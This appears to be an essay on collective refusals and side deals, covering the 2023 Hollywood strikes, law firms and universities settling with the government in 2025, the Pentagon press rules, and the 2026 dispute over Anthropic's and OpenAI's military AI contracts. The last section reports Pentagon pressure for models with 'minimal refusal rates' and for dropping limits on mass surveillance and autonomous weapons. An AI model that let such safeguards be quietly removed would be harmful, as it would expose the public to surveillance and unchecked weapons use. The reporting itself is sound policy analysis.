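The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, used interim agreements on a much larger scale. It went on strike in July 2023, more than two months after the writers. It let independent productions keep working if they accepted the terms of its last offer to the studios, including an 11 percent raise in the first year (SAG-AFTRA, 2023). By mid-August it had approved more than 200 projects (ComingSoon, *SAG-AFTRA to Stop Approving Interim Agreements for Indie Projects*), and by late September it had received more than 750 applications.

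The union checked that applicants were independent of the AMPTP and made only rare exceptions. Most of the signers were therefore not abandoning the studios' refusal, because they had never taken part in it. The union wanted them to compete with the studios. For example, the stars of the independently distributed film *Ferrari* could promote it at the Venice festival, while the cast of Netflix's *Maestro* could not promote theirs.

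Some members thought this undermined the strike. The actor Sarah Silverman attacked colleagues who took such work, and Bleeding Cool reported a common worry that the struck companies would end up distributing the films. Viola Davis declined to make a film that had the union's approval, according to LATF USA's *Interim Agreements Cause SAG-AFTRA Strike Controversy*. SAG-AFTRA replied in a letter to members that such criticism divided actors and helped the studios.

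The union had a better answer to the worry about distribution. In TheWrap's *Why SAG-AFTRA Thinks Studios Won’t Acquire Interim Agreement Films During the Strike*, the union's chief negotiator explained that a studio showing a film made under an interim agreement would have to pay the share of streaming revenue that it had refused in negotiations. But if the streaming service bears that cost, an independent producer without such a service gives up little by agreeing to it. The producers' signatures could therefore show that the wage rates were workable for some films, but they could hardly show that Netflix or Disney could afford the revenue share.

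In August 2023, SAG-AFTRA stopped offering new interim agreements to American productions covered by the Writers Guild. It said the Guild had advised it that the change would help the writers' strike. The Guild had signed more than a dozen such deals in 2007–08 but none in the 2023 strike by early August, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Adamant and argumentative, SAG-AFTRA plays new role in Hollywood strikes* (2023).

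In September the WGA tried to split the studios. Its *Negotiations Update 9-8-23* (2023) announced that the guild would negotiate with any major studio that left the AMPTP's joint talks. It added that, for each of the guild's demands, at least one executive at an older studio had privately said the company could accept it. Different executives may have accepted different demands, so perhaps no single studio would have accepted them all. The AMPTP (2023) replied the same day that its members "are aligned and are negotiating together". Less than three weeks later, the guild reached a deal with all of them. The invitation may have strengthened the studios that wanted to compromise, or made no difference.

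The actors settled in November for less than their interim terms. Kay (2023) reported a first-year raise of 7 percent instead of 11, and a streaming bonus valued at $120 million over three years instead of the share of revenue the union had wanted. Actors kept what they had already earned under the interim agreements, but the new contract governed their later pay, so the union's gains were temporary, as in the dispute the Board had cited.

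The studios have continued to bargain together. In the 2026 round, the AMPTP congratulated the writers on ratifying a new contract while still seeking agreements with the actors and directors. The actors' board approved a four-year deal that May (Hazelton, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA reveals details of new four-year deal with producers*).

### When an early deal sets the terms for others

The directors' contracts were a different kind of side agreement. The unions were resisting the studios, which settled with one union and then offered similar terms to the rest. The 2023 wage figures show how far the studios' strategy worked. The directors' figures come from SlashFilm's *Why A Directors Guild Deal Won't End Hollywood's Writers Strike This Time* and the writers' from a summary by the WGA (2023). The last column compounds the three raises.

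| Offer or deal in 2023 | Yearly raises in minimum pay | Total after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Studios' offer to the writers, 1 May | 4%, 3%, 2% | 9.3% |
| Writers' demand, 1 May | 6%, 5%, 5% | 16.9% |
| Directors' deal, June | 5%, 4%, 3.5% | 13.0% |
| Writers' deal, September | 5%, 4%, 3.5% for most minimums | 13.0% |
| Actors' deal, November | 7%, 4%, 3.5% | 15.2% |

The writers and actors had both said in June that the directors' deal would not bind them, but in August the studios told the writers that the deal would decide "any pattern issues". For most minimum pay rates, the writers got exactly the directors' raises. These were well above what the studios had offered before the strike and well below what the writers had demanded, so the directors' deal seems to have set both a floor and a ceiling for the writers' raises. For the actors it set only a floor. SAG-AFTRA's letter to members,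 *2023 Agreement reached* (2023), described their raises as "above-pattern".

An early deal can set a floor only if the other members know its terms, find them acceptable and can get them. The Screen Actors Guild (2008) refused to call the directors' deal a solution for the industry, partly because much of it was still unknown. Letterman's contract was public, but the large studios did not want its terms. Dick Clark Productions wanted the same terms but could not get them. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every developer, but granting that request would meet only the third condition.

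The directors' raises in 2023 met all three conditions, because the studios were eager to give the other unions the same. An opposed party has most reason to offer everyone the same terms when it thinks it is giving up little. Members are therefore most likely to get a floor when the opposed party also intends it to be the most they will get, and they will need some other source of pressure to get more, as the actors did.

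### Was it the deal or the strike?

August's point about 2008 also applies to 2023. The directors reached their deal a month into the writers' strike, and the studios may have raised their offer because of the strike, because they wanted the directors to settle early, or both. The directors' deal might have set a lower floor without the strike, but the writers might still have won 5 percent, or perhaps more, if the directors hadn't settled. We can't tell from the wage table which of these possibilities is right.

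Comparing the strikes doesn't show much about whether interim deals help. The writers' strike with interim deals lasted about 100 days, and their 2023 strike without them lasted 148. But the issues had changed in 15 years, and in 2023 the actors were on strike for much of the same time. The actors signed hundreds of interim agreements and won larger raises than the writers or the directors. That may be because they bargained last, after the others' raises were settled, and because a studio can sometimes film a finished script without writers but not without actors.

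The producers that signed also differed from those that didn't. Many had no streaming service, made few kinds of programme or urgently needed to resume work, and for them the union's terms were cheap compared with staying closed. The large studios could reasonably have believed that the same contract would cost them far more, even if every producer that signed it prospered.

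## Why did some US law firms and universities settle with the government in 2025 while others refused?

The law firms that President Trump threatened in the spring of 2025 had no standing organisation to bargain for them, as Hollywood's studios did, and they competed for the same clients and partners. In about three weeks, nine of them made side agreements with the government. Four others sued it, and most large firms did neither.

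Trump began in February with a memo against Covington & Burling over its ties to the special prosecutor Jack Smith, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Rattles Top Law Firms Before Bowing Out of Court Fight* (2026). He then issued executive orders against five other firms. CBS News' *Justice Department moves to drop defense of Trump's executive orders* (2026) links each order to a grievance. Perkins Coie, for instance, had represented Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, and Susman Godfrey had represented the voting-machine company Dominion in its lawsuit against Fox News. The orders imposed similar penalties. The Paul Weiss order suspended the security clearances of the firm's staff and restricted their access to government buildings, according to ABA Journal's *Paul Weiss leader cites potential 'existential crisis'* (2025). The order also required government contractors to disclose whether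 they used the firm, and told agencies to take steps to end contracts with its clients.

| Firm | What it faced | What it did in 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perkins Coie | Order, 6 March | Sued, 11 March | Judge struck down the order, 2 May |
| Paul Weiss | Order, 14 March | Settled, 20 March | Pledged $40m in free legal work |
| Jenner & Block | Order, 25 March | Sued, 28 March | Judge struck down the order, 23 May |
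| WilmerHale | Order, 27 March | Sued, 28 March | Judge struck down the order, 27 May |
| Skadden | Threat of an order | Settled, 28 March | Pledged $100m |
| Willkie Farr | Threat of an order | Settled, 1 April | Pledged $100m |
| Milbank | Threat of an order | Settled, 2 April | Pledged $100m |
| Susman Godfrey | Order, 9 April | Sued, 11 April | Judge struck down the order, 27 June |
| Cadwalader | Threat of an order | Settled, 11 April | Pledged $100m |
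| Kirkland & Ellis, Latham & Watkins, Simpson Thacher, A&O Shearman | Threat of an order | Settled, 11 April | Pledged $125m each |

The pledges add up to $940 million, the total given by Lat (2025), in *Trump Deals For Biglaw Are A Data Point*.

Four of the five firms that received an order sued, while the eight that settled after Paul Weiss had only been at risk of one. Part of the reason is probably that a firm can ask a judge to block an order it has received, but has nothing comparable to challenge if it has merely heard that one may be coming. Perkins Coie won a temporary block on part of its order six days after Trump signed it. A judge did not let the American Bar Association sue over the whole campaign until March 2026, finding that it had plausibly alleged "a realistic threat of sanctions", according to Bloomberg Law's *ABA’s Trump ‘Law Firm Intimidation’ Suit Gets Greenlight* (2026).

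The deals didn't stop other firms from suing. Jenner and WilmerHale sued on the day Skadden settled, and Susman Godfrey sued on the day five firms settled. An injunction protects the firm that wins it whatever its competitors do, so these firms did not need the others to hold out with them. Paul Weiss's settlement even gave them an argument, because an order is hard to defend as a security measure if the president will withdraw it in exchange for free legal work. Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Targeted Law Firms Fight DOJ Bid to Revive Orders* (2026) reports that they cited the settlement in their appeal briefs.

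The government's appeals are still undecided. In March 2026 the Justice Department moved to drop them, changed its mind a day later without explanation, and then argued that the orders were "well within the Presidential prerogative", according to CBS News' *DOJ asks appeals court to restore Trump's executive orders targeting law firms* (2026). Three appeals judges heard both sides in May. Simson's *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court* (2026) reports that Paul Clement, who represents the firms, said on 19 November that the case could go to the Supreme Court, particularly if the judges disagree with one another.

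### Why no joint front formed first

Brad Karp, then chairman of Paul Weiss, explained the settlement to staff in an email that Lat (2025) published in *Brad Karp's Email To Paul Weiss About Its Deal*. Karp wrote that the firm had tried to persuade others to support Covington and Perkins Coie publicly, and had then waited for support itself, but learned that certain firms were soliciting its clients and recruiting its lawyers. The New York Times' *At Paul Weiss, Panic, Poachers and a Fight for the Bottom Line* (2025) also describes competitors calling the firm's top lawyers within days of the order.

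Those competitors faced something close to a prisoner's dilemma. Speaking up for Paul Weiss might have brought them an order of their own, while keeping quiet let them pick up its business. Paul Weiss also had a problem of trust among its partners. A partner who leaves can take clients along, so each partner's reason to stay depends on whether the others will. If the biggest earners start talking to competitors, the firm can fall apart before any court has ruled. Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Is Standing Down When It Comes to Standing Up* quotes the consultant Peter Zeughauser as saying that the settling firms had capitulated to "their highest-earning partners" and to Trump supporters among their largest clients, as well as to the government.

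The firms also differed in how much the government could hurt them. Firms that depend on mergers and other large deals need regulators to approve their clients' transactions, and many of those clients hold federal contracts. A firm that mostly litigates has less to lose from a hostile government, and may even attract clients by fighting it. Of the four firms that sued, Susman Godfrey does almost nothing but litigate, and the other three have large litigation practices.

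The firms eventually made a joint statement on 4 April, when more than 500 of them signed a court brief supporting Perkins Coie. Covington and Arnold & Porter signed, as Axios' *As Big Law folds to Trump, some D.C. firms are fighting* (2025) notes, but none of the 20 firms with the highest revenue did. Those that didn't sign included Kirkland and Latham, which settled a week later, and Gibson Dunn and Sidley Austin, which never settled. Most of the signers were small firms that the White House was unlikely to single out, so a large firm learned little from their signatures about whether its peers would hold out, and could learn more from which firms had not signed.

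Most firms neither settled nor sued, and a comparison should include them. One list does, because the government drew it up before anyone had settled. On 17 March the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces laws against job discrimination, demanded information from 20 large firms about their diversity programmes. Six made deals within four weeks: Skadden, Milbank, Kirkland, Latham, Simpson Thacher and A&O Shearman. Trump issued orders against Perkins Coie and WilmerHale, and both sued. The other twelve, among them Ropes & Gray, White & Case and Goodwin Procter, neither settled nor sued, and Trump never issued an order against any of them. Several of the twelve also have large deal practices, so a firm's type of work doesn't fully explain who settled.

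In hindsight, threatened firms had a third option, which was to stay quiet and pledge nothing. The firms that settled could not have known this in early April, when the White House was still issuing new orders. The twelve may have been safe partly because courts began striking down the orders in May, or because nine settlements were enough for the White House.

### The case for settling

In May 2025 all nine firms answered questions from members of Congress. Karp (2025) wrote that the order would have destroyed Paul Weiss "even if we ultimately prevailed in court", and that the firm had a duty to protect its clients and the livelihoods of 2,500 employees. A&O Shearman's lawyers said the EEOC had demanded personal details about employees and job applicants, and extensive information about clients. Simpson Thacher's general counsel said the EEOC's letter had prompted its deal, but attached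 an email in which the firm's chair also cited "the growing threat of Executive Orders". Nearly all the firms also said that they had promised little beyond what they were already doing, and that they still chose their own cases.

Several of the firms that sued shared Karp's view of the danger. They told the courts that the orders, if enforced, would effectively bankrupt them, according to WHIO's *Appeals court to hear arguments over Trump's orders* (2026). They disagreed with Karp over whether an injunction would be enough. Karp argued in his email that it would not, because clients would still see the firm as unwelcome in Washington, and some had already said they could not stay. The four firms that sued did survive, which counts against his argument. But they depended less on corporate deals than Paul Weiss did, so their survival doesn't prove that Paul Weiss would have survived.

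### What the first deal did to the later ones

Under divide and conquer, the first member to sign gets the best terms. Paul Weiss was the first of the nine firms to settle, and it made by far the smallest pledge even though it had the worst starting position, as the only one already under an order. It pledged $10 million a year on top of the more than $130 million in free legal work that it said it already gave annually. The next three firms to settle pledged $100 million each, and most of the last five pledged $125 million each.

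*Paul Weiss Deal With Trump Haunts Industry One Year Later* (Strom, 2026) calls the first deal a blueprint for the other eight. Kirkland's lawyer told Congress it was a precedent for firms that wanted to avoid "protracted, intrusive litigation", according to CBS News' *Law firm that reached deal with Trump has provided nearly $12 million* (2026). The first deal did not limit how much the government could ask of later firms, and their pledges varied little with firm size. Kirkland, which had revenue of about $8.8 billion in 2024, pledged $125 million, while Cadwalader, with less than a tenth of that revenue, pledged $100 million. If each firm had bargained over its own exposure, the sums would presumably have differed more. They look like a standard price, which the government raised when it found that firms would pay.

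The wording of the deals also became broader. Paul Weiss and Skadden promised "pro bono" services, which usually means free work for people or causes that can't afford a lawyer. Simpson Thacher promised "pro bono or other free legal services", and Kirkland used nearly the same phrase. The difference mattered by September 2025, when Kirkland was reportedly working on trade agreements for the Commerce Department. Blumenthal, Raskin and Schiff (2025), three Democrats in Congress, objected that this work was clearly outside the deal Kirkland had described to them, which was about helping the underserved. Kirkland & Ellis (2025) replied that it remained comfortable with the agreement.

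In return, the firms mostly received relief from the government's own threats. Trump withdrew the order against Paul Weiss. The EEOC dropped its demand for information from Simpson Thacher, promised not to send the firm similar ones and gave up any related claims. Latham handed over no documents.

The government kept making requests after the firms settled. In November 2026 Kirkland's lawyer told Congress that the firm had done $11.8 million of work for the Commerce and Defense departments and other government bodies, and $18.7 million on other causes named in the deal. If all of it counts towards the pledge, Kirkland had delivered about a quarter of its $125 million in 18 months. The firm also said it had turned down requests to work on the census, on renaming the Kennedy Center and on the Postal Service's handling of mail ballots, and had suffered no repercussions. This is Kirkland's own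 account, but it suggests that a settling firm had more freedom to refuse than critics feared, at least once the administration had the public announcement it wanted. It is not known whether the other firms refused similar requests, and the same three Democrats have asked them.

### Clients and staff

Some clients punished the settling firms. *How Law Firms Respond to Executive Orders May Cost Them Clients* (Brown, 2025) reports that Microsoft and McDonald's dropped settling firms from prominent cases or reduced their business with them. *Trump's Campaign Against Big Law Isn't Over* (Best Law Firms, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that at least 11 large companies were moving work away from these firms. Well-known lawyers resigned from several of them, and 141 former Paul Weiss lawyers criticised the firm's deal.

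The settling firms' financial losses seem to have been modest. According to Best Law Firms, several of them were expected to report strong financial results for 2025. Some clients did come to value refusal more, as in the earlier example of developers who share the customers that prefer a refuser, but apparently not enough to make the settling firms regret their choice on financial grounds. Karp said that thousands of clients had contacted Paul Weiss within days to express confidence in the firm, though he had a strong interest in stressing this.

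How far the government succeeded depends on what it wanted. If it wanted free legal work, every settlement provided some, however many other firms sued. If it wanted to stop large firms from opposing it in court, it needed nearly all of them to give way, and four sued instead. Even so, it came closer to the second aim than the rulings suggest. A Reuters investigation in July 2025 found that dozens of major firms, most of which had not signed a settlement, had cut back on pro bono work and other activities that might provoke the administration.

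### Universities: the same institutions, two different answers

Universities depend on federal research money, and by the autumn of 2025 several had settled too. In July Columbia agreed to pay $221 million to recover most of the grants it had lost, and Brown and the University of Pennsylvania made smaller deals. Harvard sued over its lost grants and won in the district court in September.

On 1 October the administration approached nine universities at once, sending each the same Compact for Academic Excellence in Higher Education. Signers would get priority for federal funds. In return they would freeze tuition for five years, limit international students to 15 percent of undergraduates, and change or abolish departments that belittled conservative ideas, among other conditions.

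Sally Kornbluth, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, refused in a public letter on 10 October, writing that scientific funding should depend on scientific merit alone. Over the next ten days, Brown, Pennsylvania, the University of Southern California, Virginia, Dartmouth and Arizona also declined. Vanderbilt offered comments without accepting, and the University of Texas at Austin gave no clear public answer. None of the nine signed that month.

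Brown and Pennsylvania had settled three months earlier, and Virginia made its own deal with the Justice Department five days after refusing the compact. So principle and timidity alone can't explain which universities refused and which settled. The individual deals ended investigations or restored money that a university was already missing. The compact mainly promised a vague future advantage in exchange for lasting control over admissions and teaching. Universities lost nothing immediately by turning it down, although the document implied that they might forgo federal benefits.

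The format of the government's offer also helped the universities refuse. Each received the same text with the same deadline, and most published their replies. After MIT refused, the next university knew it would not be alone, and after four or five refusals, any university that signed would have looked bad by comparison to its own professors. The law firms had no such assurance, because they often learned of a competitor's negotiation only when Trump announced the result. The White House contacted Willkie privately in late March, and Kirkland's deal began with a conversation between its consultant and a White House official.

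A lone signatory might still have done well, since it would have had priority over eight strong competitors for grants. Trump weakened this incentive when he opened the compact to every college in the country after MIT's refusal, because priority is worth less when more universities have it. The early volunteers, such as New College of Florida, were not serious competitors of the original nine for research money.

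The united answer did not protect universities that the government then approached separately. In November, Cornell settled for $60 million and Northwestern for $75 million, both to restore frozen research funds.

### The Pentagon's press rules

The most complete refusal of the three came from journalists. The Pentagon told reporters to sign an acknowledgment of new rules by 14 October 2025 or hand in their building passes. Under the rules, officials could treat a reporter as a security risk for soliciting information that the department had not approved for release, even if it was unclassified. The Associated Press, Reuters, The New York Times and The Washington Post refused, as did the conservative outlet Newsmax. ABC, CBS, CNN, NBC and Fox News, where the defence secretary used to be a host, said in a joint statement that they would not sign. Dozens of reporters returned their passes and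 left the building. One America News, a small pro-Trump network, was among the few outlets that accepted.

As with the compact, everyone received the same demand and most answered in public before a shared deadline. The penalty was also bearable and roughly equal across outlets. A newspaper without a pass loses convenience and some chance meetings with officials, but it can still telephone its sources, and its advertisers don't leave. Signing alone had limited value. One America News kept its access to the building, but under rules that discouraged the kind of reporting access is useful for, and the other outlets had little reason to fear losing their audience to it. Being the only mainstream newspaper to sign would have been embarrassing, and each further refusal increased that embarrassment.

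Most of the journalists refused because a press pass on the Pentagon's terms was worth less to them than working without one. A high exit threshold can't explain why they held together, because the Pentagon needed only a few willing outlets to fill its press room. On 22 October it announced a new press corps of more than 60 journalists, many from outlets friendly to the administration. Staying away could not force the Pentagon to drop its rules, and most of the departing reporters must have known it.

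## What happened when OpenAI signed with the Pentagon and Anthropic did not?

The Pentagon could not replace Anthropic as quickly as it had replaced the reporters who gave up their passes. Anthropic's Claude was the first AI model the military built into its most sensitive work. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with AI developers, described a "whoa moment" when defence leaders realised how much they depended on Claude (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*).

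In July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a contract worth up to $200 million to build prototype AI tools for the armed forces (Biddle, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, 2026). Two months later, the Pentagon insisted on using Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic has told an appeals court that it agreed to drop all but two of its restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Lawfare reported that in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. The other three developers could therefore expect the same demand.

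### Two days in February

The Pentagon gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February to drop its last two limits. Officials said that if the company refused, they might force it to hand over the technology and bar it from future defence work, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. They also threatened to label it a "supply chain risk".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on the Thursday. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave a different reason for each limit. The first limit was on mass domestic surveillance. The government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life, so a promise to obey the law would permit much of what Anthropic wanted to rule out. The second limit was on fully autonomous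 weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved. Amodei accepted that these might one day be critical for national defence, but thought current models were too unreliable to power them.

The Pentagon's spokesman said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to DW. Defence officials objected mainly to letting a private company decide how the government could use AI. They feared that Anthropic might raise questions at a critical moment, but Anthropic denied that it would.

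That evening OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sent staff a memo calling the dispute "an issue for the whole industry". According to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*, Altman ruled out mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons, and said humans should stay involved in high-stakes automated decisions. He also told staff that OpenAI would seek its own Pentagon deal.

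Meanwhile, employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". They urged their leaders to stand with Anthropic and argued that the Pentagon's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand". Axios counted just over 200 signatures by Thursday evening. The total was more than 450 when Engadget published *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, and nearly 900 by early March.

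Anthropic and the Pentagon kept negotiating into Friday. New contract language had arrived overnight, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that its "legalese" would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards at will. The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown* reports that Anthropic learned on Friday morning that Hegseth's team was ready to make a key concession over loopholes such as the phrase "as appropriate". The remaining dispute was over bulk data on Americans. People briefed on the talks said that Anthropic would let the National Security Agency (NSA) use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. But it wanted a binding promise that the Pentagon would not use Claude on unclassified data bought from companies, a use Michael wanted Anthropic to allow. Michael asked to speak to Amodei, who was not on the call, and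 Anthropic declined. Hegseth soon declared the talks over.

The same day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to phase it out. Just afterward, Altman told an OpenAI staff meeting that a deal was emerging. He announced it a few hours later, according to *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026). By then Anthropic had said it would sue.

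### Do the two sets of limits protect the same things?

OpenAI published parts of its contract on 28 February. After heavy criticism, Altman asked Michael to rework the contract, and OpenAI published additional language on 2 March. The table compares both texts with what Anthropic had wanted.

| Subject | Anthropic's request | OpenAI's first text | OpenAI's additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Any lawful use, with two exceptions | "All lawful purposes" | None |
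| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even where the law allows it | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, "as consistent with" listed laws | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with data bought commercially, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons for now | No independent direction of such weapons where law or policy requires human control | None |

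OpenAI's first text mostly restated existing law. In Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models*, someone familiar with the deal said the same and explained that nobody had intended to invent new legal standards. A State Department official described the contract as permitting "all lawful use", according to University of Minnesota Law School's *Prof. Alan Rozenshtein Interviewed by The Atlantic About Pentagon’s Deal With OpenAI* (2026). The first text did not give Anthropic what it had asked for on surveillance. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the text mentioned only "private information", which might have left the Pentagon free to analyse location, browsing and financial records bought from data brokers.

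The second text came much closer. OpenAI reported that the Pentagon now understood the limit to prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including with commercially acquired personal data, which was roughly the promise Anthropic had failed to get three days earlier. Some of the wording is still loose. The ban covers only "deliberate" tracking, so the Pentagon could perhaps run bulk data on Americans through a model for some other stated purpose. It also begins with "consistent with applicable laws", and buying the data is lawful. I think most readers would still take the clause as a ban on tracking Americans with bought data, since it would otherwise add almost nothing.

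The Pentagon may have had several reasons for giving OpenAI what it had just refused Anthropic, and the published documents don't show which mattered most. The loose wording may have made the terms easy to concede. The Pentagon was also in a weaker position by then, because it had cut off Claude and the backlash was endangering its deal with OpenAI, the replacement. It's also possible that the data was never the main obstacle. A Pentagon official said that the new language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance'", and accused Anthropic of "personal vendettas". An OpenAI official told staff that Amodei had offended the department's leaders, partly with blog posts.

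OpenAI also said the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use its models. In that respect its deal was narrower than what Anthropic had offered. But the promise is not in the clauses OpenAI published, so outsiders have only OpenAI's description of it.

The gap on weapons stayed open. The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words* points out that OpenAI's clause applies only where law or policy requires human control, and that the relevant Pentagon directive asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment" without requiring a person to approve each attack. OpenAI's main answer is that it supplies its models only through the cloud, and it argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. But a drone could in principle get its targeting decisions from a server. A Google researcher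 interviewed in Nolan's (2026) *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* says current models are too slow and too large to build into a drone, but that may change.

OpenAI says its contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws as they stand today, so later changes to those laws could not loosen the limits. The published text makes this clear only for the weapons directive, which it cites by date. It also relies on "applicable law" and "Department policy", with no date for either.

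Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security work, argued more generally that critics who don't trust the government to interpret laws and contracts honestly have no reason to think Anthropic's restrictions would have held either. She is right that an explicit ban doesn't guarantee compliance, particularly on a classified network, but it does leave less to interpret. A Pentagon lawyer who wants to analyse bought data under a lawful-use clause only has to show that the purchase was legal, while under Anthropic's ban the same lawyer would have to argue that the project was not mass surveillance.

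### Was there a joint refusal to break?

Parallel statements can amount to a joint refusal even without a pact. Whether these did depends more on whether the companies were refusing the same thing. Anthropic refused two uses of its model and refused to sign a lawful-use clause that didn't exclude them. Altman's memo endorsed limits on the same uses but did not reject the clause. It proposed a contract allowing any use except those "unlawful or unsuited to cloud deployments", which is close to what OpenAI signed the next day.

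The employees who signed the open letter seem to have assumed more than this. They asked their leaders to "continue to refuse" the Pentagon's demands, as though both companies were already refusing. Google's leaders had not taken Anthropic's position, and a year earlier Google had removed its public pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. OpenAI had been expanding its Pentagon work for weeks. On 6 February it signed a document agreeing to an expanded version of its 2025 contract, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026).

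The letter's reasoning was sound for a stag hunt, in which each member refuses only if it trusts the others to refuse too, but the signatures could not supply the missing information. Altman could learn from them what some of the staff wanted, but not whether Google's leaders would turn down a contract, and Amodei could not learn what OpenAI was negotiating. According to *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger thezvi, OpenAI believed that antitrust law barred it from consulting Anthropic about terms, so the two companies never discussed them. Thezvi warns that some of the post's private sources may be wrong. Altman has said that he did not know exactly what the Pentagon had offered Anthropic.

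Anthropic and OpenAI shared a public position on surveillance and weapons for about a day, but only Anthropic refused the clause, so OpenAI had no refusal to abandon there. OpenAI's deal is a contested settlement on the two uses. Companies often leave their options open in this way. According to The Decoder, Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, says the leading developers deliberately keep their rules on military use vague so that executives stay flexible.

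If we treat the four developers as a group anyway, Elon Musk's xAI was the first to leave, when it accepted "all lawful purposes" earlier that week. But the Pentagon did not see xAI's model, Grok, as a full substitute for Claude, and kept negotiating with the others. The Pentagon could get what it wanted from a single developer only if that developer had a model comparable to Claude.

### The companies that signed later

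Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) dates Google's deal with the Pentagon to 27 April. That week, more than 600 employees asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified military work, Quartz (2026) reported. Their letter later had about a thousand signatures. A similar protest in 2018 had made Google give up Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the military. This time, Google's leaders told staff that the company "proudly" works with the armed forces. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, said the company had since closed many of the internal mailing lists that employees had used to organise, and that layoffs had weakened workers across the industry.

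Google accepted looser terms than OpenAI had. Under its agreement, Google's technology is "not intended" for mass domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Fortune that this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, said that Google would have to remove technical safeguards that stopped the government from doing something lawful, and that OpenAI's published text contained no such duty. He cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract and that the rest might undermine its assurances.

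Unlike the Hollywood directors' pay rises in 2023, OpenAI's deal did not set a minimum for later signers. Either the Pentagon didn't offer Google the same protections or Google didn't insist on them. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who had spent two months trying to prevent Google's agreement, called it "shameful".

On 1 May the Pentagon named the companies it had cleared to put AI on its classified networks. The first announcement listed seven, and the Pentagon added Oracle later that day (Breaking Defense, 2026). The other seven in the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* are SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The department wrote that it wanted to avoid depending on any one vendor, an understandable aim after its experience with Anthropic. The agreements show that by May the Pentagon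 could have lost almost any one supplier without much trouble. They don't show that a refusal collapsed, because most of the eight companies had never said they would refuse anything.

The public still knows little about these contracts. In July a letter from Senator Warren's office, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), criticised the Pentagon for telling Congress and the public so little about its use of the AI tools. In September The Intercept published more than 400 pages of contract papers obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. Many of the pages are heavily redacted, and the only classified-network contract among them is OpenAI's.

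One document in the set describes "OpenAI Mission Models", which are for national security work and have "minimal refusal rates". Agreeing to this would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement in February that it would not supply models with the "guardrails off". OpenAI says that the document was an early draft and that the Pentagon removed the phrase "minimal refusal rates" at its request. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents is marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. The Pentagon later said that none of its active contracts with OpenAI contains the phrase.

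The papers show what the Pentagon was asking for, but they don't prove that OpenAI gave up its safeguards. The contract OpenAI signed on 27 February has a section on testing and refining the same "Mission Models", but the government has blacked out all of that section's text. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's account until someone releases it.

### Did OpenAI help or undercut Anthropic?

OpenAI gave three main reasons for signing. It said it wanted to calm the conflict between the government and AI developers, and that it thought its technical safeguards would protect the shared limits better than Anthropic's contracts had. It also said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to all AI developers and to try to resolve its dispute with Anthropic.

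The deal did not calm the Pentagon's conflict with Anthropic. On 4 March, five days after OpenAI signed, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. OpenAI had told the government it opposed the designation. Altman wrote on 2 March that OpenAI had been "genuinely trying to de-escalate things" but that its haste had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". The deal may have spared OpenAI from similar treatment, but OpenAI had claimed a benefit for the whole industry.

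OpenAI's argument about safeguards is better. A company that relies on a written ban has to find out that its customer broke it. OpenAI runs its own filters on the models it supplies, keeps staff with security clearances involved, and can in principle block a request before anyone acts on it. Altman told staff that if a model refused a task, the government would not force OpenAI to make it comply. But this protection lasts only as long as the Pentagon tolerates it. In September a federal appeals court accepted that the way Anthropic had trained Claude could constrain military operations, and that the Pentagon could treat this as a supply-chain risk even if Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery. By the same reasoning, the Pentagon would seem to have at least as strong a case against OpenAI's safeguards if it came to dislike them, because OpenAI keeps access to its models and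 can update its filters whenever it likes.

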